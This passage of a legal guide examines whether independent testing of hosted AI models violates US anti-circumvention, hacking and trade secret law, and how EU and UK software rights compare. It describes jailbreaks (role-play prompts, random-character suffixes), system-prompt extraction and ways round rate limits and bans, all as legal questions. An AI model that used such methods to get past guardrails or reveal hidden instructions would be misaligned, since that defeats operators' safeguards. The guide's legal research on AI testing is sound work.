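| Encryption research (permanent) | Studying flaws in the encryption that protects copyrighted works | A lawfully obtained copy; a good-faith attempt to get permission first; no infringement or breach of other laws |
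| Security testing (permanent) | Finding or fixing a security flaw in a computer, system or network | Permission from the owner or operator; no infringement or breach of other laws |
| Good-faith security research (temporary) | Finding or fixing a security flaw in a computer program | A lawfully acquired device, or permission from the system's owner or operator; precautions against harm; results used mainly for security or safety |

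None of these exceptions fits an uninvited tester of a hosted model. A hiring-bias audit has nothing to do with compatibility or encryption, and both security provisions require the operator's permission to test its servers. The temporary exemption drops that requirement for a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, but a person with a ChatGPT account has not acquired OpenAI's servers. The exemption also excludes research on bias, hate speech or copied pictures, unless a court would call those security flaws. Even developers seeking compatibility can fail to qualify for the compatibility exception, as the bnetd volunteers did in *Davidson v. Jung*.

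The limits also matter for software that the tester possesses, such as the small AI models that run on some phones. If the manufacturer encrypted the model, a researcher who decrypts it is clearly circumventing an access control. The temporary exemption would probably cover a study of whether the software leaks the owner's location, but not one of whether it prefers male job applicants, even though *Sega* might excuse the copying in both.

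### The 2024 petition

The request for an AI exemption began when Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office to let people circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, supported him, as did two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy. They wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The two policy groups also wanted to include AI systems that don't generate text or pictures.

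A group of academics, several of whom had worked with Longpre on the safe harbour paper, filed in support and called the purpose "trustworthiness" research. They said companies used account rules, rate limits and guardrails to keep researchers out, and that the threat of section 1201 liability added to researchers' fear of losing their accounts.

Three sets of opponents replied, and no AI developer was named among them. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, warned of damage to "all software markets". DVD CCA and AACS LA, which license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, feared that the exemption would reach disc players with AI features. Joint Creators II said the researchers had not identified any access control they needed to circumvent. Joint Creators II and the disc licensors also argued that the real obstacle was the terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot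 override.

The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner each wrote to the Office stressing the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, went further and supported an exemption. It proposed dropping the usual condition that researchers use a lawfully acquired device or have the operator's permission, because most of the research was unauthorised. The Register had "significant reservations" about this proposal, pointing out that high-volume testing runs on the operator's servers and that the cost might affect the operator's ability to offer free or cheap services.

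As a fallback, the NTIA suggested reading the existing security research exemption to cover some AI research, arguing that a biased or discriminatory output can be a security flaw. The Register declined. Nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, and its permission requirement would still have excluded most testers.

The Librarian adopted all the Register's recommendations, including the one against this exemption, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

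### Logins, rate limits and guardrails

The Register's reasoning was much more favorable to testers than the result. In her recommendation, published by the U.S. Copyright Office, she considered three kinds of barrier and concluded that section 1201 probably did not cover how researchers got past any of them.

She had no doubt that a login system is an access control, so a researcher who hacked one could violate the section. But the supporters described researchers who logged in with valid credentials, using either new accounts opened after a ban or a colleague's account. Most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention, even if the person had no permission to use the password, because the login system works as designed when someone enters a valid password.

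A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given period. The Register thought this was not an access control, because it requires users to refrain from sending requests rather than to supply anything. Some researchers deal with rate limits by waiting longer after each error message. OpenAI's documentation explained this method with sample code, and the Register regarded it as closer to compliance than circumvention. Other researchers switch between internet addresses, and for this method she relied on *Couponcabin v. Savings.com* (2016), in which a website had blocked traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. The court rejected the section 1201 claim because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

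In her view, guardrails of every kind also fail to control access, because a user doesn't need any special information to get an answer, and a "near infinite variety of prompts" gets through. The filters were also inconsistent. In one study in the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though the researchers used no tricks to evade them. In a test of 200 requests, Nvidia's guardrail software blocked 97% to 99% of the harmful ones, but also 2% to 5% of the helpful ones.

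The Register also doubted that jailbreaking is circumvention. One study described a chatbot that refused to answer a question about malware until the researchers presented the question as part of a role-play. She saw nothing to suggest that the system processed this prompt differently from any other. A technique that adds a string of seemingly random characters to a forbidden request came closest to traditional circumvention, but even that might not bypass the model's training any more than a cleverly worded prompt does. She reached a similar view of fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on their own data, partly because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

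The Register denied the petition mainly because an exemption would not have solved the researchers' problem. Companies could still close accounts, change models without notice or refuse to sell more usage. She found no project that section 1201 had stopped. *MasterKey*, a jailbreaking study, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main tests because repeated attempts led to account suspension, but it didn't say that the law had deterred the research. It also didn't report any trouble testing models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, had opened two more accounts and finished his project, and the Register saw no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. His co-authored paper didn't give her enough evidence that he had lost much time or money because of the bans.

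She also thought an exemption could backfire by implying that any testing outside its terms was illegal.

### How far a court would follow the Register

A tester sued under section 1201 would quote the recommendation, but in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The Register was also cautious, writing that the research "does not appear to implicate section 1201" and tying her findings to the evidence the parties had given her.

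Those parties also had different incentives from the parties to a lawsuit. To get an exemption, the supporters had to suggest that their own research might be illegal without one. The disc licensors, who wanted the petition to fail, argued that getting past a guardrail gives nobody "any more or less access" to a copyrighted work. In a lawsuit, the tester would make the licensors' argument, and the developer would bring engineers to explain how its filters restrict access, which is evidence the Register did not hear from any developer.

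*MDY v. Blizzard* is the best precedent for an AI developer. Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft included a program called Warden, which scanned players' computers for bots and removed players who used them. The Ninth Circuit held that Warden effectively controlled access to the live game world, even though some of its checks ran after the player had entered. An AI developer could compare Warden to a system that checks each prompt and blocks users who misbehave. The Register's analysis of rate limits and guardrails does not mention this ruling.

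The comparison is imperfect because the live game world was a copyrighted work, while a chatbot's next answer usually isn't. The developer would have to argue that the guardrail protects the model or the surrounding software, which the user is already using.

The system prompt is different because copyright probably covers some of its wording. The NTIA agreed with the Register about logins and rate limits but disagreed with her about system prompts. It thought that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to get a system prompt from a model trained not to reveal it has circumvented an access control.

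The NTIA has the better argument on this point. The Register's observation that countless prompts get past the guardrails is a good answer about access to the chatbot, but most of those prompts don't reveal the hidden instructions. A tester could still reply that an access control, as the statute defines it, has some approved way to gain access. A model trained never to reveal its instructions gives chat users no approved way to see them.

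The Register saw no indication at the time that companies running hosted models had used section 1201 to deter such research. The following year, OpenEvidence included a circumvention claim in its suit against Pathway. No court ruled on the claim, but other developers can now copy it.

### Robots.txt and YouTube downloads

OpenAI has won a ruling that helps testers. Ziff Davis, the publisher of PCMag and Mashable, alleged that OpenAI violated section 1201 by ignoring its robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which parts of a website to avoid. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the claim, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

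By the same reasoning, a clause in the terms of service is not an access control, and neither are the machine-readable instructions that Google's terms require automated programs to follow. A tester who ignores either may break a contract but doesn't circumvent an access control. The ruling helps testers less with a filter that blocks an answer, because the filter does stop the user from getting it, at least until the user finds another wording.

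*Cordova v. Huneault* (2026) is less favourable to testers. One YouTube creator accused another of using ripping software to download his videos. Anyone could watch the videos on YouTube, but a federal magistrate judge in California let the section 1201 claim go forward on the theory that YouTube could separately control access to the downloadable files. A developer could make the same argument about its system prompt, because the public may use the chatbot but not see the instructions behind it. However, the ruling came early in the case, and ripping software interferes with YouTube's technical protection more directly than a typed question interferes with a chatbot.

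Record companies have made similar allegations about YouTube against two AI music companies, in *UMG v. Suno* and *Sony v. Uncharted Labs*. Such claims raise another distinction in the statute. Section 1201 forbids circumventing an access control. If a measure only restricts copying, the section forbids supplying tools to circumvent it, but not circumvention itself. A tester could argue that a guardrail only restricts what people may take from a service they have already entered. That argument is stronger for ordinary answers than for a system prompt, which the user was never supposed to see.

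Google sued the scraping company SerpApi under section 1201 to protect its search results. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile, as Mike Masnick reported on Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page. The dismissal came from the federal court for northern California, where a developer in San Francisco would probably sue a tester. It is only mildly encouraging for testers, since Google could file a better complaint.

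### The 2026–27 rulemaking

The Register had invited researchers to return with better evidence, and they can now do so in the next proceeding. On 28 October 2026, the Copyright Office published a notice that groups the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), supporters must file their evidence by 7 December, opponents must file by 22 February 2027, and replies are due by 22 March. Any resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

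The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will have to go through the full process. So the security research exemption will probably continue with the same limits.

According to Gayed (2026), *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an article for investors, the notice groups 25 petitions into the ten classes. Gayed names six of the classes: captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, repair and two for video games. None of these concerns AI research. Petitions closed on 24 August, so unless one of the other four classes covers AI research, a new exemption for AI testers could not take effect before the following cycle, in 2030.

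Gayed also reported that the Office had confirmed that an existing exemption allows researchers at nonprofit universities, within its limits, to circumvent digital locks to compile data sets for training AI models. A university could therefore break the lock on e-books it owns to help train a model, but it has no comparable exemption for testing a company's finished model.

An exemption also might not protect testers who publish their methods, because the Librarian can excuse the act of circumvention but not the separate offence of supplying tools for it. In *Corley*, the tool was the DVD decryption program, which a magazine had posted on its website. If a court decided that jailbreaking is circumvention, a developer might argue that a published jailbreak prompt is a circumvention tool. The argument fails if guardrails aren't access controls.

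### The university team's risk

The 20,000 prompts in step 2 are unlikely to violate section 1201. If the team uses its own API key and slows down when it reaches a rate limit, it is using the service much as OpenAI's documentation suggests. Jailbreak prompts would add some risk, but the Register's reading covers them. Liability for $4 million is a remote possibility because the developer would have to persuade a court that even the ordinary prompts were acts of circumvention.

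Step 3, obtaining part of the system prompt, carries the most risk. If the model revealed a few lines in answer to an ordinary question, the team bypassed nothing. If the team needed a jailbreak, the developer could cite the NTIA's view and *MDY*, and the team would cite the Register. The damages would probably be modest. For example, thirty successful jailbreaks would cost the team at least $6,000 if the court treated each as a separate act. The team could reduce the risk by first asking the developer for the relevant text.

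In step 5, the team continues on a colleague's account after the ban. Most district courts would find no circumvention because the password is valid. But a federal judge in northern California held in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010) that unauthorised use of a password can be circumvention, and the Ninth Circuit has not settled the disagreement. The Register added that her finding was "not an approval of this conduct", so the team can't treat it as permission.

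## Whether breaking the terms is hacking or theft of trade secrets in the US

Logging in with a colleague's valid password may not circumvent an access control, but a developer could still call it hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without permission and lets the victim sue. If the tester obtained something the developer kept hidden, such as a system prompt, the developer could also sue for theft of trade secrets. Federal prosecutors can charge hacking and trade secret theft as crimes, but not an ordinary breach of contract. Testers therefore need to know whether breaking the terms of service is enough for either claim.

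### What counts as unauthorised access

The CFAA's main provision covers anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". It applies to practically every computer connected to the internet, including the servers that run a hosted model. Congress did not define "without authorization", but courts generally apply it to people who had no permission to use the computer at all. A person exceeds authorized access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

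For years, prosecutors and companies argued that a contract could decide what a person was entitled to obtain. By that argument, a tester with an ordinary account would commit a federal crime by sending a prompt the terms forbid.

Judge John Bates of the federal trial court in Washington rejected that reading in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether the algorithms on employment websites discriminate. They planned to create fake job seekers and fake job listings, which the websites' terms prohibited. Before starting, they sued the government and argued that prosecuting them would violate the First Amendment. Bates didn't reach that question, because he concluded that their research would not break the statute. He did not think private companies should be able to define federal crimes through terms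 that few users read and that the companies can change whenever they like.

This is the hacking case closest to an AI bias audit. But Bates is a trial judge, so his reading does not bind other courts, and the researchers were asking whether they could be prosecuted, not defending a lawsuit by a website.

The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, a person exceeds authorised access by getting information from an off-limits area of the computer, such as a restricted file or database, not by getting permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. It worried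 that the government's reading would make criminals of people who use a pseudonym on Facebook.

In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can block access or only a technical barrier can. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing probably does not block access on either view, because it restricts what people do with a chatbot they are allowed to use.

A year later, the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that scraping public profiles was probably not access "without authorization", even though LinkedIn had sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop. A page that anyone can view needs no authorization. But hiQ still lost on the contract claim, partly because it had used fake profiles. Ropes & Gray note that the judgment included a permanent injunction, so hiQ had to stop scraping anyway.

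### After a ban or a warning

The legal position changes once a company tells a particular person to stay out. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's accounts on several social networks. Facebook users gave it their passwords, and it sent promotional messages through their accounts. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched addresses and carried on. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms is not hacking "without more", but that continuing after the letter was. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that this was so even though the users had consented.

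The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out and forbid them to return, whatever the friend wants. A banned researcher who borrows a colleague's ChatGPT account threatens no one but is otherwise in much the same position.

The facts of *United States v. Nosal* (2016) are even closer. David Nosal left a recruitment firm to set up a rival, and the firm ended his access to its computers. Former colleagues who had joined him then used the password of his old assistant, who still worked at the firm and had agreed to share it. The Ninth Circuit upheld Nosal's conviction under the CFAA. Judge Stephen Reinhardt, who had written the *Sega* opinion, dissented because he feared the ruling would make ordinary password sharing a crime.

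The *hiQ* court distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook's pages were behind a login. So a ban should matter more if a company requires everyone to sign in to its chatbot than if it lets people use it without an account. The *Power Ventures* court also wrote that getting round an IP address block does not by itself make use unauthorized, because the user may not know about the block.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

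In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied these cases to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon. The assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome. In March a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop the assistant from entering users' Amazon accounts, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes.

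The appeals court cancelled the order because Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the court regarded the assistant as a tool, so the person using it was the one with access. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals. Amazon asked a larger panel of the court to review the decision (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

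The American Civil Liberties Union, which had represented the *Sandvig* researchers, joined a brief against Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. But the decision gives a banned tester little protection. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that the court distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users. A research team that sends prompts from its own computers is in the position of those users rather than that of Perplexity.

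The ruling is more useful to an organisation that makes testing software for others. If the software runs on the researcher's machine and contacts the developer from there, the researcher is probably the only one with access. If the organisation's own servers send the prompts, the situation looks more like Power Ventures. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) observes that the court focused on who had access rather than on whether that person had permission. A user whose agent ignores a warning therefore can't rely on the ruling either.

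### The $5,000 threshold and California law

A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an offence, and in *Power Ventures* the court counted the hours Facebook's staff spent investigating. At a large AI company, a few days of engineers' time could cost that much. A tester would reply that the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* linked loss to technological harm, such as corrupted files, and that a chatbot answering questions is working normally.

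California's computer crime statute has no $5,000 minimum, and McCarthy considers it broader than the federal one. Amazon's claim under it failed for the same reason as its federal claim. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the California statute does not cover someone who takes data they are generally allowed to take but uses a method the terms forbid. That holding helps a tester who scripts prompts on a consumer website, as long as the company hasn't banned the tester.

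### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or online service safer. The policy is worded much like the security research exemption from section 1201, but it does not require a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, so it is more useful to someone testing a hosted model.

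A red-teamer who makes an AI agent leak another customer's emails has clearly found a security flaw. Showing that a chatbot prefers male job applicants, or that an image generator can reproduce a film still, probably doesn't count as finding one. The policy has no separate protection for AI safety research.

The Department also said, more helpfully for bias testers, that breaking an access restriction in a website's terms is not enough to justify federal charges. Neither is creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites, which is almost exactly what the *Sandvig* researchers had wanted to do. However, prosecutors may treat access as unauthorised after the owner has clearly revoked permission, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter that the person received and understood. Even a genuine security researcher would then have to rely on the protection for good faith.

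The policy only guides federal prosecutors' discretion. Congress gave companies their own right to sue, which they keep even if the Department declines to prosecute. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or give defendants a right to enforce it, and a later administration could rewrite it without an act of Congress.

### When obtaining a secret is improper

Trade secret law is unusually permissive of reverse engineering. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Acquiring such a secret is unlawful only if the person used "improper means" or had reason to know that somebody else had. The statute's list of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach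 of a duty to maintain secrecy, but the statute expressly excludes reverse engineering. Congress wrote this rule into the statute, whereas the court in *Sega* had to reach a similar result through fair use.

A tester's ordinary findings shouldn't raise a trade-secret issue, since anyone with an account can measure how often a public chatbot gives bad medical advice. The system prompt is more likely to be a trade secret. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bloomberg Law in *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) that extracting system prompts is "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering".

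A clause against reverse engineering may not make reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. The statute mentions breach of a duty to maintain *secrecy*, and a user who promises not to take a product apart has not necessarily promised to keep quiet about it. Justice Carlos Moreno of the California Supreme Court wrote separately in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), which concerned the same DVD decryption program as *Corley*, that a company can't use a consumer form contract to change the statutory meaning of improper means. The majority assumed without deciding that someone had acquired the secret improperly.

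The federal exclusion lists reverse engineering alongside "any other lawful means of acquisition", so developers can argue that it doesn't cover reverse engineering in breach of contract because that isn't lawful. That reading seems weak, because a breach of contract has its own remedies. A contract clause banning reverse engineering may still help a developer show that it took reasonable measures to protect a secret. But Camilla Hrdy of Rutgers University told Bloomberg Law that a company can't create a secret by "slapping 'no reverse engineering'" on a product and releasing it to the public.

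Using a false identity is riskier for the tester because misrepresentation is on the statutory list of improper means. But the tester must have obtained the secret through the lie. If a company offers everyone the same chatbot, a researcher who signs up under a false name gets nothing they couldn't have gotten under their real name. If the service admits only doctors, a researcher who pretends to be one gains access through the lie.

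Courts have occasionally found other conduct improper too. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), the Fifth Circuit held that photographing an unfinished chemical plant from an aeroplane could be improper, although the photographers broke no other law. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) is more relevant to anyone sending prompts in bulk. Compulife let the public request life insurance quotes from its database, and a competitor used a bot to collect millions of them. The Eleventh Circuit held that this could be improper even though each quote was public, because a bot can take far more than any person could by hand. It would be difficult to extend that ruling to a bias audit, whose answers don't reproduce the developer's model, but it fits large-scale distillation better.

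Developers also have to keep improving their defences. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, Gershenson and Pope (2026) foresee an arms race as more information becomes readily ascertainable. If a company knows that people regularly extract its system prompt and does nothing about it, it will find it harder to claim that the prompt is secret.

### OpenEvidence's three lawsuits

OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers doctors' medical questions, sued three companies in 2025. Trade secrets and hacking were the heart of its case against Pathway.

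| Defendant | Filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical | February 2025, Massachusetts | OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway |
| Veracity Health | June 2025, northern California | Settlement announced to the court on 31 October 2025 |
| Doximity | June 2025, Massachusetts | Settlement reported on 20 October 2026 |

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Louis Mullie, a co-founder of Pathway, registered with a Florida doctor's professional identification number and six weeks later sent dozens of prompts that mixed medical questions with requests for the chatbot's hidden instructions. OpenEvidence sent a cease-and-desist letter in December 2024 and said that Pathway accessed the service once more afterwards. It also said that investigating and blocking the accounts cost well over $5,000, enough for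 a claim under the CFAA if a court accepted that kind of cost as a loss.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) mainly argues that Pathway had obtained nothing. It doesn't argue that Pathway had lawfully reverse engineered a product, though that defence might have been expected. Pathway said the case rested on one 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. It added that OpenEvidence had never identified what was secret about its prompt, and that Anthropic publishes some of its own prompts. Mullie had used his real name, and as a Canadian doctor he had no American identification number to give. Pathway also said that OpenEvidence's staff had used invalid numbers to try Pathway's product.

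Pathway's argument about acquisition was strong, because the civil statute requires someone to acquire, disclose or use a secret, and a person who tries and fails to get one has done none of these. OpenEvidence alleged only "on information and belief" that the attempt succeeded, meaning it suspected this but couldn't yet prove it. Pathway's answer to the hacking claim was weaker. It cited *hiQ* and argued that OpenEvidence was a public website, but people without accounts could ask only two questions a week, far fewer than the dozens Mullie allegedly sent, and registered medical professionals used a more powerful model.

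OpenEvidence dropped the case without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. The terms of the Veracity settlement weren't immediately available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

Doximity fought for longer. In September 2025 it asked the judge to throw out the case as an attempt to stifle competition, and in November two rivals accused OpenEvidence of a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. The companies had sued each other before they settled. The settlement, reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026), closed the last of the three suits without a final judgment on whether extracting a system prompt is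 theft.

OpenEvidence made a useful concession for testers in its complaint, accepting that companies commonly benchmark each other's chatbots. It compared this to a soft drink maker buying a rival's bottle and tasting it, and compared prompt injection to sneaking into the factory for the recipe. An independent tester who only measures a chatbot's answers is doing the kind of benchmarking that OpenEvidence accepted.

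### A rival and a university

Trade secret law has no general exception for research, so a university that acquired a secret by improper means could be liable just as Pathway could. The differences are mostly in what a plaintiff could prove and how much a court could award. Pathway sold a competing product, so it plausibly wanted to use the prompt. A court can make a rival hand over the profit it gained from a secret and can double the damages for malicious conduct. A team that describes its methods openly and sells nothing has no such profit and looks much less malicious.

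Publication could make the university's position worse. Printing a whole system prompt permanently destroys its secrecy, whereas a rival that steals a trade secret normally keeps it to itself. The developer could therefore claim the value it lost. In *Bunner*, the California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't always prevent a court from ordering someone to take down a trade secret, but it relied partly on the lack of public interest in the technical details of DVD encryption. Hidden instructions that make a chatbot favour some job applicants are of much greater public interest. A lower court lifted the order against Bunner in 2004 because the decryption program had already spread across the internet.

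Federal law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A tester who thinks a system prompt shows illegal discrimination can report it this way before deciding what to publish.

### Steps 3 to 5 of the example

The university team still has a valid account when it obtains part of the system prompt in step 3, so the developer would have to argue that the prompt is an off-limits area under *Van Buren*. It could point out that the model was trained to refuse such requests. The team would answer that it used the same chat window as everybody else and that the developer's own server sent the text. The team seems to have the better argument, although no appeals court has decided the point. Its argument would be much weaker if it had tricked an AI agent into opening another customer's files,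 since its account plainly gives it no access to those.

The trade secret claim at step 3 depends on how the team signed up. If it used its real name, it can argue that it reverse engineered a public product, and breaking the contract probably doesn't change that. A team that posed as a corporate customer to get a version with different instructions would have a serious problem. Either way, the developer would have to identify what was secret and valuable in the lines the team obtained, which is difficult if those lines are only instructions to be polite.

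The account's closure in step 4 creates no liability for the team, which can keep analysing the answers it already has. The risk of a claim based on *Power Ventures* depends on the notice the company gave. A lawyer's letter telling the university to stop using the service is the clearest kind of ban. An automated email saying that one account has broken the rules is less clear, but Anthropic's terms bar a banned user from every other account, and a judge might read the email and the terms together. If the company gave no notice, as when Midjourney first suspended Southen, such a claim is harder to make, at least until the user tries to log in and finds the account closed.

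Step 5 is where the team could plausibly commit a crime, because it knows about the ban and uses a colleague's password to get round it, as Nosal's associates did. Its academic purpose isn't a defence under the statute, and the Justice Department's policy gives it little protection if the study is about bias rather than security. Extracting more of the system prompt through the colleague's account would also be easier to call misrepresentation, because the developer thinks it is serving somebody else.

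The team would have a better defence if the colleague, who isn't banned, ran the remaining prompts personally, because under *Amazon v. Perplexity* the colleague would then be the person with access. But the developer might argue that the team caused that access, which could matter under California law. If the colleague is acting for a banned team, both may also still be breaking the contract. The safest course is to appeal against the ban and wait for an answer before sending another prompt.

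## The European and British right to observe and test software

EU and UK copyright law lists certain things that a lawful user of a program may do, including some ways of studying it, and voids any contract term that prohibits them. US fair use covers a wider range of purposes, but *Bowers* and *Davidson* suggest that an American user can give it up by clicking "I agree". However, the European permission most useful to AI testers covers only people with a right to use a *copy* of a program, and someone who types questions into ChatGPT may not have that right.

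### The listed rights

The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), known as the Software Directive, sets the copyright rules for programs that member states must follow. It replaced a 1991 directive that contained the same rights. Under Article 5(3), a person who has "a right to use a copy of a computer program" may "observe, study or test" how the program works, without the owner's permission, to determine the ideas and principles behind it. The person may do this while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program, provided they are entitled to do those things. Article 8 makes any contrary contract term "null and void".

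Article 6 allows a lawful user to decompile a program when this is indispensable for making an independently written program work with it. The necessary information must not already be readily available, and the user may decompile only the parts that matter for compatibility. Accolade's work on the Genesis might well qualify, but a safety study would not. Article 6 also forbids the user to pass on the information unless compatibility requires it, so a researcher couldn't publish it.

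The UK adopted these rules while it was an EU member and kept them after it left. Section 50BA of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* closely follows Article 5(3).

| Activity | EU Software Directive | UK 1988 Act | Can a contract forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing, studying and testing | Article 5(3) | Section 50BA | No (Article 8; section 296A) |
| Decompiling for compatibility | Article 6 | Section 50B | No (Article 8; section 296A) |
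| Correcting errors | Article 5(1) | Section 50C | EU: not entirely. UK: yes |

In *Top System v. Belgian State* (2021), a supplier sued the Belgian government's recruitment office for decompiling part of a program to switch off a faulty function. The EU Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors without meeting the conditions in Article 6. A contract can regulate how the purchaser does this but can't rule it out. The ruling helps people who want to repair software on their own computers, but it does little for a tester who wants to report a fault in a hosted model, because the tester has no code to decompile and can't repair the developer's server.

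Article 6 is narrower than *Sega*, which excused disassembly for any "legitimate reason". A European who suspects that an app secretly sends out the user's location generally can't disassemble it to check, but can run it and watch what it sends, even if the terms forbid it.

### SAS v. World Programming in Europe

A dispute between two makers of statistical software shows how much the difference matters, because courts in Europe and the US ruled on the same licence. SAS Institute, a North Carolina company, sells software that runs programs written in the SAS language. World Programming Limited (WPL), a British company, wanted to sell a cheaper alternative that could run the same programs. Between 2003 and 2009, WPL acquired at least twelve copies of the SAS Learning Edition, a low-cost version for students. To install it, a user had to click "Yes" to a licence that banned reverse engineering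 and allowed only "non-production" use.

WPL never saw SAS's source code. Its developers ran the same programs through the Learning Edition and their own product, compared the results, and changed their own code to make the results match more closely. Like AI testers, they learned about a program from its responses to chosen inputs, although they did so to build a competing product.

SAS sued WPL in London in 2009. It argued that Article 5(3) only confirmed what a licence already allowed, so a student licence didn't cover commercial research. WPL replied that the article limits the kinds of act a user may perform, such as running the program, but not their purpose. Mr Justice Arnold preferred WPL's reading in 2010 but asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance. He wrote that if standard terms could override Article 5(3), owners could easily get round it, "contrary to the important public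 interest which underlies" it. A later judgment, *IBM United Kingdom Limited v LzLabs GmbH & Ors*, quotes his reasoning at length.

In *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), the CJEU largely agreed with him, holding that copyright in a program does not protect what the program does, the language it uses or the format of its data files. A licensee may study the program even for a purpose outside the licence, provided that the licensee doesn't infringe the copyright and performs only acts that the licence permits or the loading and running needed to use the program. The Court said that Article 5(3) exists to stop owners from protecting ideas and principles "by means of a licensing agreement".

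Arnold then dismissed SAS's claims in 2013, except for one about text that WPL had copied from SAS's manuals. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision later that year. Lord Justice Lewison explained that a program's functionality, meaning "what it does and how it responds to particular inputs", is an idea, not protected expression. That definition suits a bias audit well, since how often a model favours male applicants is a fact about how it responds to particular inputs. 8 New Square's *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd [2013] EWCA Civ 1482*, a summary by a London barristers' chambers, notes that there was no infringement even if WPL's use fell outside the licence.

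### The same licence in North Carolina

SAS had also sued in North Carolina in January 2010. WPL won there on copyright in the software, but SAS won on the contract, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the contract ruling in 2017. Writing for the court in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited*, Wilkinson (2017) explained that the parties had agreed to North Carolina law, which has no equivalent of the Software Directive. The licence's ban on reverse engineering had an exception for laws that "specifically prohibit such restriction", but the exception did not help WPL under North Carolina law. OpenAI and Anthropic include similar exceptions in their terms.

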